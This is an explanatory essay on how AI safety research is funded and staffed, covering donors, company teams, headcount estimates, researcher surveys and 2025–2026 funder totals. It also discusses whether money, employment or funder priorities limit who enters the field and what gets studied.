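# Whether money and employment limit AI safety research

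## How safety research is paid for, and what it means to call it constrained

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical. Researchers use mathematics, code and experiments on models to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a problem called alignment, or to detect when the systems do not. The rest concerns policy, such as what a government should require before a company releases a powerful model. The field is small compared with the industry it studies, and its researchers are paid by a handful of donors, a few AI companies, some universities and, increasingly since 2023, governments.

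People who call the field "constrained" by money or jobs may mean that good candidates cannot afford to join it, that researchers in it cannot afford to leave or criticise their employers, or that everyone ends up studying what their funders or employers prefer. Any of these could be true without the others, and telling them apart first requires knowing who pays whom.

### Who pays, for how long, and who decides

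Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their safety staff out of investment and revenue. Most of the jobs are permanent salaried posts, often with company shares as part of the pay. Management decides what the teams study and how much computing power they get, and can later change those decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's dataset of the field's events and grants from 2005 to mid-2026.

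Non-profit research organisations rely on grants from foundations and rich individuals. Directors and staff choose the research, within the limits of what they told donors they would do, and they must keep raising money. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, received $9.4 million from its main donor in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. A grant booked in one year often pays for work in the next, so spending varies less than these figures. Some of the larger non-profits have since reduced their reliance on any one donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives one example. Non-profits can also offer lasting jobs to people on short placements. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI policy institute, lists three former Research Scholars who were offered more permanent roles there.

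Universities pay professors from their own budgets, but most doctoral students and research staff depend on outside grants that run out after a few years. The professor sets the topic and the grant panel narrows it. The university decides whether the money can be spent.

Government institutes run on public budgets, and ministers set their remit. The best funded is Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The *Genealogy* links the new name to a real shift towards autonomous cyber risk. Governments also fund outside researchers. The British institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for 60 projects, each receiving between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, which is a vendor's blog post and not the best authority.

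Finally, some funders pay individuals directly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, the Long-Term Future Fund has historically made 100 to 200 grants a year of $5,000 to $200,000 each, with part-time staff equivalent to about one full-time person. Once a funder has agreed to the topic, an independent researcher on such a grant has more say over it than almost anyone else in the field, and has no employer and no promise of renewal.

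A university researcher can rely on an AI company for next year's salary without being employed by one. According to Granted AI, OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for independent research with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

### From a few patrons to several kinds

AI safety research had very little money in the 2000s. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* reports that large donors were rare and that small ones supplied a substantial part of the budget of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The field's other early institution was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 with a gift from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the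 Future of Humanity Institute* that the gift was enough for a few people for three years, and that staff worked on temporary contracts.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's account of those years. The institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. It took European Union money for a project on the ethics of human enhancement and tried to protect time for its own questions alongside it. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the period that "we have to chase academic funding pots". This forced the staff into less relevant work, which might in turn put off the private donors who could have freed them from it.

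In 2014 the field still consisted almost entirely of these two institutes. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) estimates that they spent a total of $1.75 million that year. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for safety research. Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million. The first round of grants offered about $7 million, for up to three years, to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

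Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended $1,186,000 towards that round. By its own account, it also supplied one person who took part in the review panel's meetings and another who helped design the final budgets of some grants. It then became the field's dominant funder. The *Genealogy* puts its giving to technical safety research at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million at the peak in 2021. Its giving between those years was uneven, and $30 million of the $43.2 million recorded for 2017 was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

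Company teams grew over the same period, at first partly by hiring from the institutes. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI around 2016, and the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that such moves could inflate the spending figures. It estimated that a company researcher cost roughly $300,000 a year. When someone left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI, the recorded spending on their work could therefore rise about tenfold, even though the field had gained no researchers. The same caution applies to every later chart of safety spending that includes the companies.

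Dependence on a few patrons hurt safety research in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the exchange's money, had announced about $160 million at its launch and had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients by the time of the collapse. Some recipients had to give money back. Governments began funding safety research the next year, and public money has since caught up with the old philanthropic total in the *Genealogy*'s count of individual grants, although a state institute's budget is not really comparable to a grant to a three-person charity. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still the largest private funder by far, and it is more than doubling its giving in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

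### What makes a constraint binding

An increase in total funding does not show whether money is what the field lacks. In development economics, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2008) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that reformers in a poor country should look for the particular constraint holding back growth there, since they have little political capital to waste on the rest. The premise, as Rodrik puts it in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, is that "not all constraints bind equally". In a research field, the binding constraint is the input where adding a little more would produce more research, while adding a little more of the other inputs would not.

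Take a team with one supervisor, who has time to guide two junior researchers, and a budget that would pay six juniors at $100,000 a year each. Suppose a junior needs both a salary and guidance to produce anything useful. Then the number of productive juniors is the smaller of two figures:

- juniors the team can pay: $600,000 ÷ $100,000 = 6
- juniors the team can guide: 1 supervisor × 2 = 2

Suppose a team has enough money for six researchers at $100,000 each but can supervise only two. Supervision is the constraint, and $400,000 sits unused. If a donor gave another $100,000, the team would have enough money for seven researchers but still couldn't take on a third. Half of another supervisor's time would let it do so.

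If the team spends $200,000 of its budget on a second supervisor, the remaining $400,000 pays for four juniors, which is as many as two supervisors can guide. Output doubles on the same budget. A third supervisor at the same price would undo the gain, because the team could guide six juniors but pay only two. The binding constraint has moved from supervision to money. The field's constraint can shift in the same way, so a diagnosis from 2019 may be useless in 2026.

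If qualified supervisors would join the team in the example for $200,000, then the team was constrained by a rule or habit of reserving its money for juniors. If nobody suitable would join at that price, a higher offer might still work, but perhaps only by hiring someone away from another safety team, which would help this team but not the field.

The Future of Humanity Institute experienced both conditions. In its first years, a little more unrestricted money would have paid for research the staff already wanted to do. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but a large part of it went unspent. Sandberg, a member of the institute who says his account is not unbiased, blames the faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring altogether. Ough also reports the other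 side, including a former colleague's view that the institute brought serious problems on itself by being uncooperative. The two accounts disagree about who was at fault, but on either account, another million pounds in 2021 would have funded almost no additional research.

Real teams are less rigid than the arithmetic. A supervisor with time for two people can take on a third and guide all three a bit worse. More of any one input therefore usually helps somewhat, and the "binding" input is the one where a small addition would help most. Which shortage people see also depends on their position. If six good candidates apply for two supervised places, the four who are turned away will experience a lack of funding or jobs, whatever the field as a whole is short of.

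### Three claims and how to test them

Calling safety research "constrained" can mean several different claims, and each needs different evidence. For each claim, the table gives one result that would support it and one that would count against it. Vesting, in the second row, is the schedule by which employees come to own shares promised as part of their pay.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
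|---|---|---|
| Money limits who can enter | Of applicants whom a funder ranked about equally, those who just won a grant are doing safety research two years later much more often than those who just missed | The near-misses get in at the same rate by other routes, or the winners find no supervisor or post and drop out |
| Employment limits who can leave or speak | Departures and public criticism rise after a company drops a restrictive contract term, or after shares vest | Staff with little to lose leave and speak no more often than comparable colleagues with a lot to lose |
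| Funding steers what is studied | Researchers change topic when their funder changes priorities, while similar researchers with other funders do not | Researchers keep their topics through changes of funder, and topics that funders dislike flourish anyway |

High rejection rates don't by themselves show that safety research is short of money. The 2015 grant round funded about one applicant in eight, and the Alignment Project had 60 places for more than 800 first-round applications, or about one in thirteen. Those odds would show a shortage only if many of the rejected applicants could have done good work with the grant, and we can't tell that from the number of applications.

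An employee who never criticises their company may fear losing their shares, may be content, or may think that arguing inside the company does more good than giving an interview. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to compare people with different amounts at stake, or the same people before and after their stakes change. A restrictive contract proves that the company had a means of pressure, but not how many people stayed quiet because of it.

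To judge whether funding steers research, people point to mismatches between money and output. The *Genealogy* finds only $1.04 million of itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while its count of papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. These figures could mean that the topic grew without much backing from funders, but they fit equally well with companies having steered people towards it, since much of the best-known work came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose payrolls do not appear in any grant database. A funder can also shape a field without changing anybody's mind. If it supports only people who already share its interests, each of them will truthfully report complete freedom, but the field will still shift towards those interests.

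The remedies also differ. More stipends for newcomers would not help an employee with unvested shares. A fund for people who want to quit their companies would help that employee, but it could worsen donors' steering of research if one donor paid for all of it.

### Why private means matter even when money is plentiful

Even a field with more money than it can spend could favour people with savings over equally able people without them, because newcomers may have to support themselves while they wait for a grant. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving decides within six weeks on career transition grants, which support people while they move into this kind of work, and within three months on capacity-building grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was changing its leadership as of April 2026 and may pay late. A person who spends $3,000 a month and waits three months needs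 $9,000 in hand before the first payment arrives, and a good deal more if the application is rejected.

Wealth also helps researchers become known to funders. Several of the largest funders, including Coefficient Giving, find most of their grants through their own research rather than through open applications. This favours people whom grantmakers already know, and becoming known often takes months of unpaid or badly paid work near influential people in the field. Savings also bear on the other two claims, because a researcher with two years' expenses in the bank can leave a job or work on a question that no funder likes.

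Immigration status can also limit a researcher's ability to leave an AI company for independent work. Many work visas, including the American H-1B, depend on an employer who sponsors the worker, and a grant paid directly to an individual usually comes without a sponsor. A foreign researcher who has enough savings to leave and a funder for independent work may still have to do that work in another country.

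## Counting the researchers and describing who they are

AI safety research has no professional register, so anyone who wants to know its size has to build a list. Stephen McAleese built one in 2022 and estimated that about 300 people did technical work and about 100 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His 2025 count, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), was about 600 and 500. Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one.

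The size of the field matters to a donor. An extra $10 million a year comes to about $17,000 per researcher in a field of 600, and less than $2,000 in a field of 6,000. Recent estimates of the field's size differ by about a factor of ten, mostly because they include different people.

### How to build a headcount

McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then visited their websites and checked each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn, what it had published and who was associated with it. He used these to estimate the number of FTEs at each organisation, which he calls an intuitive guess. For the AI companies, he relied on research agendas and papers, and tried to count only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. His estimates were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind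 and 15 at OpenAI.

His technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. Three of the 70 had stopped doing technical safety research by 2025: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a group at New York University. Excluding them and their 25 FTEs leaves 67 organisations and 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs.

To estimate growth, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. The best fit for the technical list was growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in FTEs. At 21%, the workforce doubles about every three years and eight months. If that rate held for one more year, the 604 FTEs counted in September 2025 would have grown to a projected total of about 730 by September 2026 (604 × 1.21 = 731).

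A straight line fits the number of non-technical researchers well, meaning the total rises by about the same amount each year. McAleese puts the growth at roughly 30% a year, but under a linear trend that percentage falls as the total rises, so it would be a mistake to project it forward.

### Why the growth rate is uncertain

McAleese had no record of how many people each organisation employed in earlier years, so he used its 2025 number for every year since its founding. He counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. He counted 15 at OpenAI in every year from 2016, although its Superalignment team alone had about 20 people at one point.

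The effect is largest in the early years. His curve has about 50 technical researchers in 2015, 30 of them at Google DeepMind. A reader who was in the field at the time commented that he would have guessed at most 30 people in total, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes the curve too flat, so true growth was probably faster than 21%. Missing organisations cause an error in the other direction. One that closed in 2017 is hard to find by searching the web in 2025, and leaving it out makes the early counts too low.

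Other ways of calculating the rate give quite different answers:

- Fitted curve, with 2025 staff backdated to each founding: 21% a year
- Fitted curve from the 2022 list, with staff rising steadily after each founding: 28% a year
- From 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025: (600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 = 26% a year
- The same comparison for listed organisations only: (604 ÷ 220)^(1/3) − 1 = 40% a year

The last line needs explaining because the 2022 count has a row called "other" and the 2025 list doesn't. That row held about 80 of the 300 people counted in 2022, and covered independent researchers, scattered academics and people on training programmes. McAleese filled it by looking up everyone who had posted over six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. Without that row, the 2022 count is about 220, which is a fairer starting point. Some of the 40% increase must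 still come from better searching, because he found organisations in 2025 that he had missed in 2022.

Safety research would be keeping up with the rest of AI if it grew at 40% a year, but not at 21%. Another reader of McAleese's post suggested that research on making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year, partly because the number of machine learning papers doubles about every two years. If capabilities research grows at 35% and safety research at 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher falls by about a tenth every year. If safety research grows at 40%, the ratio rises slightly.

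### Who is missing from the list, and who should not be on it

McAleese in effect counted the people who work at AI safety organisations. His list leaves out university researchers who work on safety full-time in groups that don't use the label, and company engineers who spend, say, two days a week on safety. An academic who commented on the post said he knew the count missed people doing technical safety research at universities, and he expected the same elsewhere. McAleese accepted the point and said he might add an "other" category.

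The 2025 technical list includes a couple of named individuals but leaves out all other independent researchers. This omission matters for studying money and employment because independent researchers have the least of both. Even if many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to organisations or for short projects, there are clearly more than two grant-funded individuals.

One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. The 2022 chart showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 chart showed more than 100 for the same year. If McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working in the field all along, the commenter reasoned, then the current total is probably also too low, by something like 50 to 100%. Applied to the 604, this would give:

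- 50% more: 604 × 1.5 = 906 technical FTEs in September 2025, or about 1,100 a year later at 21% growth
- 100% more: 604 × 2 = 1,208 technical FTEs in September 2025, or about 1,460 a year later

The reasoning is weaker than it looks from the numbers. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, as the commenter supposed, but had also started backdating current staff. Backdating raises the 2016 figure without adding anyone new to the count, and it doesn't change the 2025 figure. Comparing the 2025 count with the forecast from his first count is a cleaner test. His 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he found 604, 25% more. Even that gap includes both people he had previously overlooked and people who had just arrived.

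Some rows in the technical list should be smaller. The list includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a programme that trains new researchers, and 10 at a London safety centre "and related programs", but much of their work supports other people's research. One version of the list also counted Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader noticed.

The non-technical list also overstates the number of researchers. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there pointed out that perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 15 at the funder Open Philanthropy. In the version with 489 FTEs, 161 were at organisations McAleese labelled as research, 223 at governance organisations and 79 at advocacy organisations.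 Some governance organisations, such as GovAI, do research full-time, but campaigners at Pause AI mostly do not. The number of people doing policy research must be well below 500.

The same thing happened in 2022, when a commenter went through the non-technical list, found whole organisations with no full-time researchers, and argued for about 55 people instead of McAleese's 93 at the time. People who know technical research tend to think he counted too few, while those who know the policy organisations tend to think he counted too many, so scaling up the combined total of 1,100 by a single factor would be wrong.

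### Counts from 2026 and what each one includes

McAleese's figures for AI companies are the most open to challenge, because outsiders can see little of how the companies allocate staff. Olson (2026) describes trying to get better figures in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March Bloomberg column that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies would not give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

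Glass.ai put 119 of the 373 at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. The main reason is probably that Glass.ai used a broader definition. It included people who keep the systems secure, people who try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. McAleese looked for teams that do technical safety research.

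OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all of its main teams, so the figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risk. That may well be true, but defining safety work this broadly also makes a company look best. The companies could settle the matter by publishing staff numbers along with the definition they used.

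Replacing the 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in McAleese's total with Glass.ai's 373 gives 604 − 85 + 373 = 892 technical FTEs, before adding any academics or independent researchers. This calculation mixes two definitions and two dates, and Glass.ai's figure includes xAI. Still, the result is close to the bottom of the commenter's range. Both estimates are flawed, but their rough agreement makes a figure around 1,000 for late 2026 look easier to defend than 604.

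Other estimates are much larger. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which Qureshi (2026) wrote in February for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include more than alignment. The article also discusses people who might use AI to build weapons or seize power, and those working to prevent this could include biosecurity specialists who appear on no list of AI safety organisations.

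Todd, who has long written about the size of the field, was asked how many people work on the narrower problem of misalignment. Going by his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands". He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, but had not published them. In 2022 he had counted about ten technical groups of about ten people each.

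Including support roles can triple the headcount. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reproduces an older 80,000 Hours estimate of about 400 people working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, three quarters of them in technical research, and about 800 more in complementary roles. People tend to quote the 400 without its 90% confidence interval, which ran from 200 to 1,000.

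| Who counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs at listed safety organisations | 604, September 2025 | McAleese |
| The same, plus policy, governance and advocacy staff | about 1,100, September 2025 | McAleese |
| Staff with safety-related work at four AI companies | 373, March 2026 | Olson |
| People focused on the most important challenges from AI | a few thousand, February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
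| People working on misalignment | thousands | Todd |

The estimates are less independent than they look. In 2022, 80,000 Hours and others drew on the same database, AI Watch, and a researcher who checked it found that it left out several entire organisations, including GovAI. Everyone who relied on the database repeated its gaps, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimates were accurate.

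Another shortcut is to count the labels researchers choose for themselves, but this is a poor measure. McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, which would be growth of nearly 90% a year. Some of the new tags surely belong to people who had studied technology policy for years and changed their description once AI became a better subject to be known for.

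The right count depends on the decision. Someone estimating how much research a budget will fund needs the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), while someone designing legal help for company employees needs the number of people on the payroll, including those who spend only part of their time on safety. The supervision problem in the last section's worked example requires the number of researchers experienced enough to guide others, which none of these counts reports separately.

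### Whether more people means more research

A headcount treats everyone alike, although research output is usually very uneven. McAleese tried to allow for this in his 2022 count with Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb about publishing. It states that the number of authors with X publications is

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

where C is the number of authors with just one publication and n is usually about 2. For posts on the Alignment Forum, McAleese found that 2.3 fitted best. With C = 80, the formula gives about 16 people with two posts (80 ÷ 2^2.3), 6 with three and fewer than one with ten.

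If the field doubles in size, C doubles, and so do the number of authors at every level of output and the total number of publications. On this model, each new group of entrants has the same proportion of very productive people as the existing field, so growth doesn't lower average output per author.

A commenter drew a gloomier conclusion from Price's law, according to which half of all contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 400 researchers, 20 people would produce half the work. With McAleese's count of 604 it would be about 25 people, and doubling the field to 1,208 would raise that only to about 35. If the law holds, a programme that brings in a hundred newcomers matters mainly for the two or three exceptional people who might be among them.

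Neither law can settle the question for a funder. Both describe how publications are distributed among people who already publish, but publications differ in value, and a forum post can be trivial or start a research programme. Both laws also assume that newcomers resemble the people already there. That assumption would be wrong if new entrants could not find supervisors, or if the most able people had already joined.

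### Where they work and what they work on

McAleese's list also shows roughly who employs the field. In one version, sorted by employer, about 15% of active technical FTEs are at four large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), 21 or 22% are in universities, and 8 or 9% are in government, almost all of them at Britain's AI Security Institute. More than half are at non-profits, start-ups and other small organisations. The ranges allow for the Apart Research duplicate. If Glass.ai's figures for the companies are more accurate, the four companies would employ about 40% of the total (373 of 892, plus Meta's five), and the typical safety researcher would be much more likely to hold company shares.

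Two surveys give very different pictures of who the researchers are. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in technical research on AI reliability and security. They began with researchers who were first authors on important papers on each topic. Only 53 rated any topics, and 43 of those answered the questions about themselves. Around half were academics, and one worked mainly for a government.

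*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics. The team recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. To qualify, an attendee needed some record in research, such as one published paper or a senior post. The team also recruited through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93, 71% were in universities.

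| Employer | McAleese's technical list | O'Brien and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 21–22% | about half | 71% |
| Companies, non-profits and start-ups | about 70% | about half | 27% |
| Government | 8–9% | 1 person | 2% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If Bo and colleagues had drawn 93 people at random from a field that was 71% academic, their result would typically have fallen within about nine percentage points of that figure. The difference comes from where each team looked. Academics go to conferences and put their names on papers, and their employers encourage both, while company staff may do work that their employer keeps private. Only seven of the 93 respondents came from industry, which is too few to support conclusions about researchers at AI companies.

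McAleese's figure for universities, by contrast, is too low, because he searched for organisations that present themselves as working on safety, and university departments rarely do. His low figure and Bo and colleagues' high one could both come from honest counts of the same field. Bo and colleagues also included AI ethics, which covers issues such as discrimination by automated systems and has a larger following in universities.

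The same differences affect any breakdown by topic. On McAleese's list, organisations he classes as interpretability groups have about a fifth of the active technical FTEs, and those that evaluate what models can do have about a sixth. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems that was once MIRI's speciality, is down to about eight people. These shares are rough because McAleese gives each organisation a single label. He counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, for example, though Anthropic also does other kinds of safety research. He puts nearly a third of the total under "miscellaneous".

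Of Bo and colleagues' respondents, 34% did mainly technical work, 28% studied AI using social science methods, 27% worked on governance and 11% on philosophy or theory. The team deliberately sought out people in under-represented areas, which is sensible for comparing disciplines but means the shares can't be used to estimate the field's make-up. O'Brien and colleagues asked about technical topics, and 84% of their respondents gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise.

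Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines less than social scientists and governance researchers did. A survey that relies on respondents to pass it on to colleagues will therefore tend to stay within one part of the field. Bo and colleagues were studying why so few researchers run studies with human participants, and respondents named lack of time, funding and access to participants as the most serious obstacles. People who had given up on such studies may have been less inclined to fill in an unpaid questionnaire about them, so the survey may understate how many researchers a lack of funding has deterred.

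### Country, education and experience

Bo and colleagues' 93 respondents worked mostly in North America (47%) and Europe (44%), and only eight worked elsewhere. The field probably is concentrated in those two regions, where most of its funders and the best-known AI companies are, but the survey can't show how strongly, because traveling to an international conference takes money and sometimes a visa, and both are easier to get from a wealthy country.

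China is the most obvious gap in McAleese's lists. His technical list has one Chinese university group, a team of ten at Peking University, and his non-technical list has a handful of Chinese organisations with a few dozen staff. A reader advised him to go through Chinese research institutes, many of which he had presumably missed by searching in English. Chinese researchers may do a good deal of work that counts as safety research by any reasonable definition, but his lists can't show how much.

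In Bo and colleagues' sample, 44% had a doctorate and another 24% were working towards one, while 14% had or were completing a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. The many doctorates are unsurprising, since 71% of respondents were at universities. The share may be a lot lower among company engineers and independent researchers. The figure therefore doesn't show that the field requires a doctorate, and it is not a good reason for employers to ask for one in job advertisements.

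Experience was short. Respondents had spent 4.4 years on average in AI safety or ethics research. A third of them had two years or less, and about one in six had eight or more:

| Years of experience | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 31 | 33% |
| 3–5 | 32 | 34% |
| 6–7 | 14 | 15% |
| 8 or more | 16 | 17% |

A fast-growing field would have a large share of beginners even if nobody ever left. If a workforce grows by 21% a year and keeps everyone, about 32% of its members will have arrived in the last two years (1 − 1 ÷ 1.21² = 0.32). The survey's figure of 33% is close to this, though the match may be a coincidence given how Bo and colleagues found their respondents. A large share of beginners is therefore not evidence that people are dropping out. Measuring that would require following the same people over several years.

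Years in the field are also a poor guide to a person's age or general seniority. A professor of statistics who took up AI safety last year has one year of experience on this measure, the same as a student who has just graduated and needs supervision, even though the professor could supervise four people. For the same reason, the 16 respondents with eight or more years are not a count of possible mentors.

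### Gender, age and family background

Bo and colleagues asked respondents for their country, sector, role, education and experience, but not their gender, age or family income. McAleese recorded organisations rather than individuals, so his lists don't include this information either. None of these counts therefore shows whether people from well-off families are more likely to enter the field, which is the question that bears most directly on money.

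Training programmes and online communities are obvious sources of such figures, but each would leave out different people. A programme can describe the people it admitted, and perhaps everyone who applied, but someone who couldn't live on the stipend may never have applied. A survey of an online community reaches people who read its website, so it would miss most researchers who came into safety work through an ordinary job at a company or a laboratory in Beijing. Combining the results would not fix this, because some people would appear in several samples and others in none.

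Education is an unreliable stand-in for family background. Children of wealthy parents are more likely to take advanced degrees, but doctoral students in the sciences often receive a stipend, and a student with no money and a good scholarship looks identical in Bo and colleagues' data to one whose parents paid for everything. It would be better to ask how many months a person could have gone without income when they first tried to enter the field. Funders could easily add this question to their application forms, with a promise that the people judging the application would not see the answer. They would need to keep rejected applicants' answers too, because successful applicants' answers alone cannot show whom a lack of savings kept out.

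## Measuring the money and how an individual gets it

Most funders publish something about what they give, but few publish anything about the people they turn away. The most complete list of what funders give is the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals in public. The bulletin covers thirteen private funders and leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, so the last column of the table shows where each 2026 figure comes from.

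| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation (non-profit that owns part of OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises rich donors) | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, several causes |
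| Astralis Foundation (pools several donors' money) | no figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons (new joint grant round) | $0 | $45M | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
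| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | almost $0 | $11M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor's fund) | no figure | $10M | €50M spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly money left in the old fund |
| Total (sum of rows) | $566M | about $1.85B | |

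McAleese's 2025 lists included roughly 1,000 people outside the big AI companies. Dividing $566 million among them gives about $560,000 each, far more than it can cost to employ most of them. But his lists missed many people, and grants also pay for computing power, training courses and several years of work at once, so the total is a poor guide to how many salaries the money could cover.

### How far to trust the totals

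Even the largest and best documented figure is uncertain. The bulletin's $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of $324.3 million from the funder's published list of AI grants and $85.0 million from a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. The lists also change retroactively. The broader fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million in two weeks this autumn, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

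Coefficient adds some grants to its lists late or not at all. For 2026, the lists showed 88 grants worth $286.9 million but omitted three large ones that Coefficient had announced elsewhere: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these gives about $527 million, roughly half of the $1 billion plan. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest Coefficient has already promised.

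It is also unclear what the $1 billion covers. The bulletin applies it to all catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. But in the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expect to direct about that much to AI grants alone.

Adding up the rows also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, so those dollars appear in two rows for 2026. The overlaps the bulletin identifies are small next to the total, but they matter more for the smaller funders, where individuals usually apply.

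More seriously, the 2026 column mixes money paid with money promised or hoped for. Manifund had actually moved $7.05 million by 1 November. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and young people's use of AI. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Across all its programmes, the foundation had reportedly announced $815 million and paid out just under $200 million.

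### How much depends on one donor

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the private giving in the table for 2025 ($409 million of $566 million). Its share is 69% using the $351 million that it reported, and 67% using only its list of AI grants. Its share of all spending on safety research must be lower, since governments and AI companies also pay for a good deal of it.

If Coefficient had halved its giving in 2025, the field would have lost about $205 million. The other funders together gave $157 million, so they would have had to more than double their giving to replace it.

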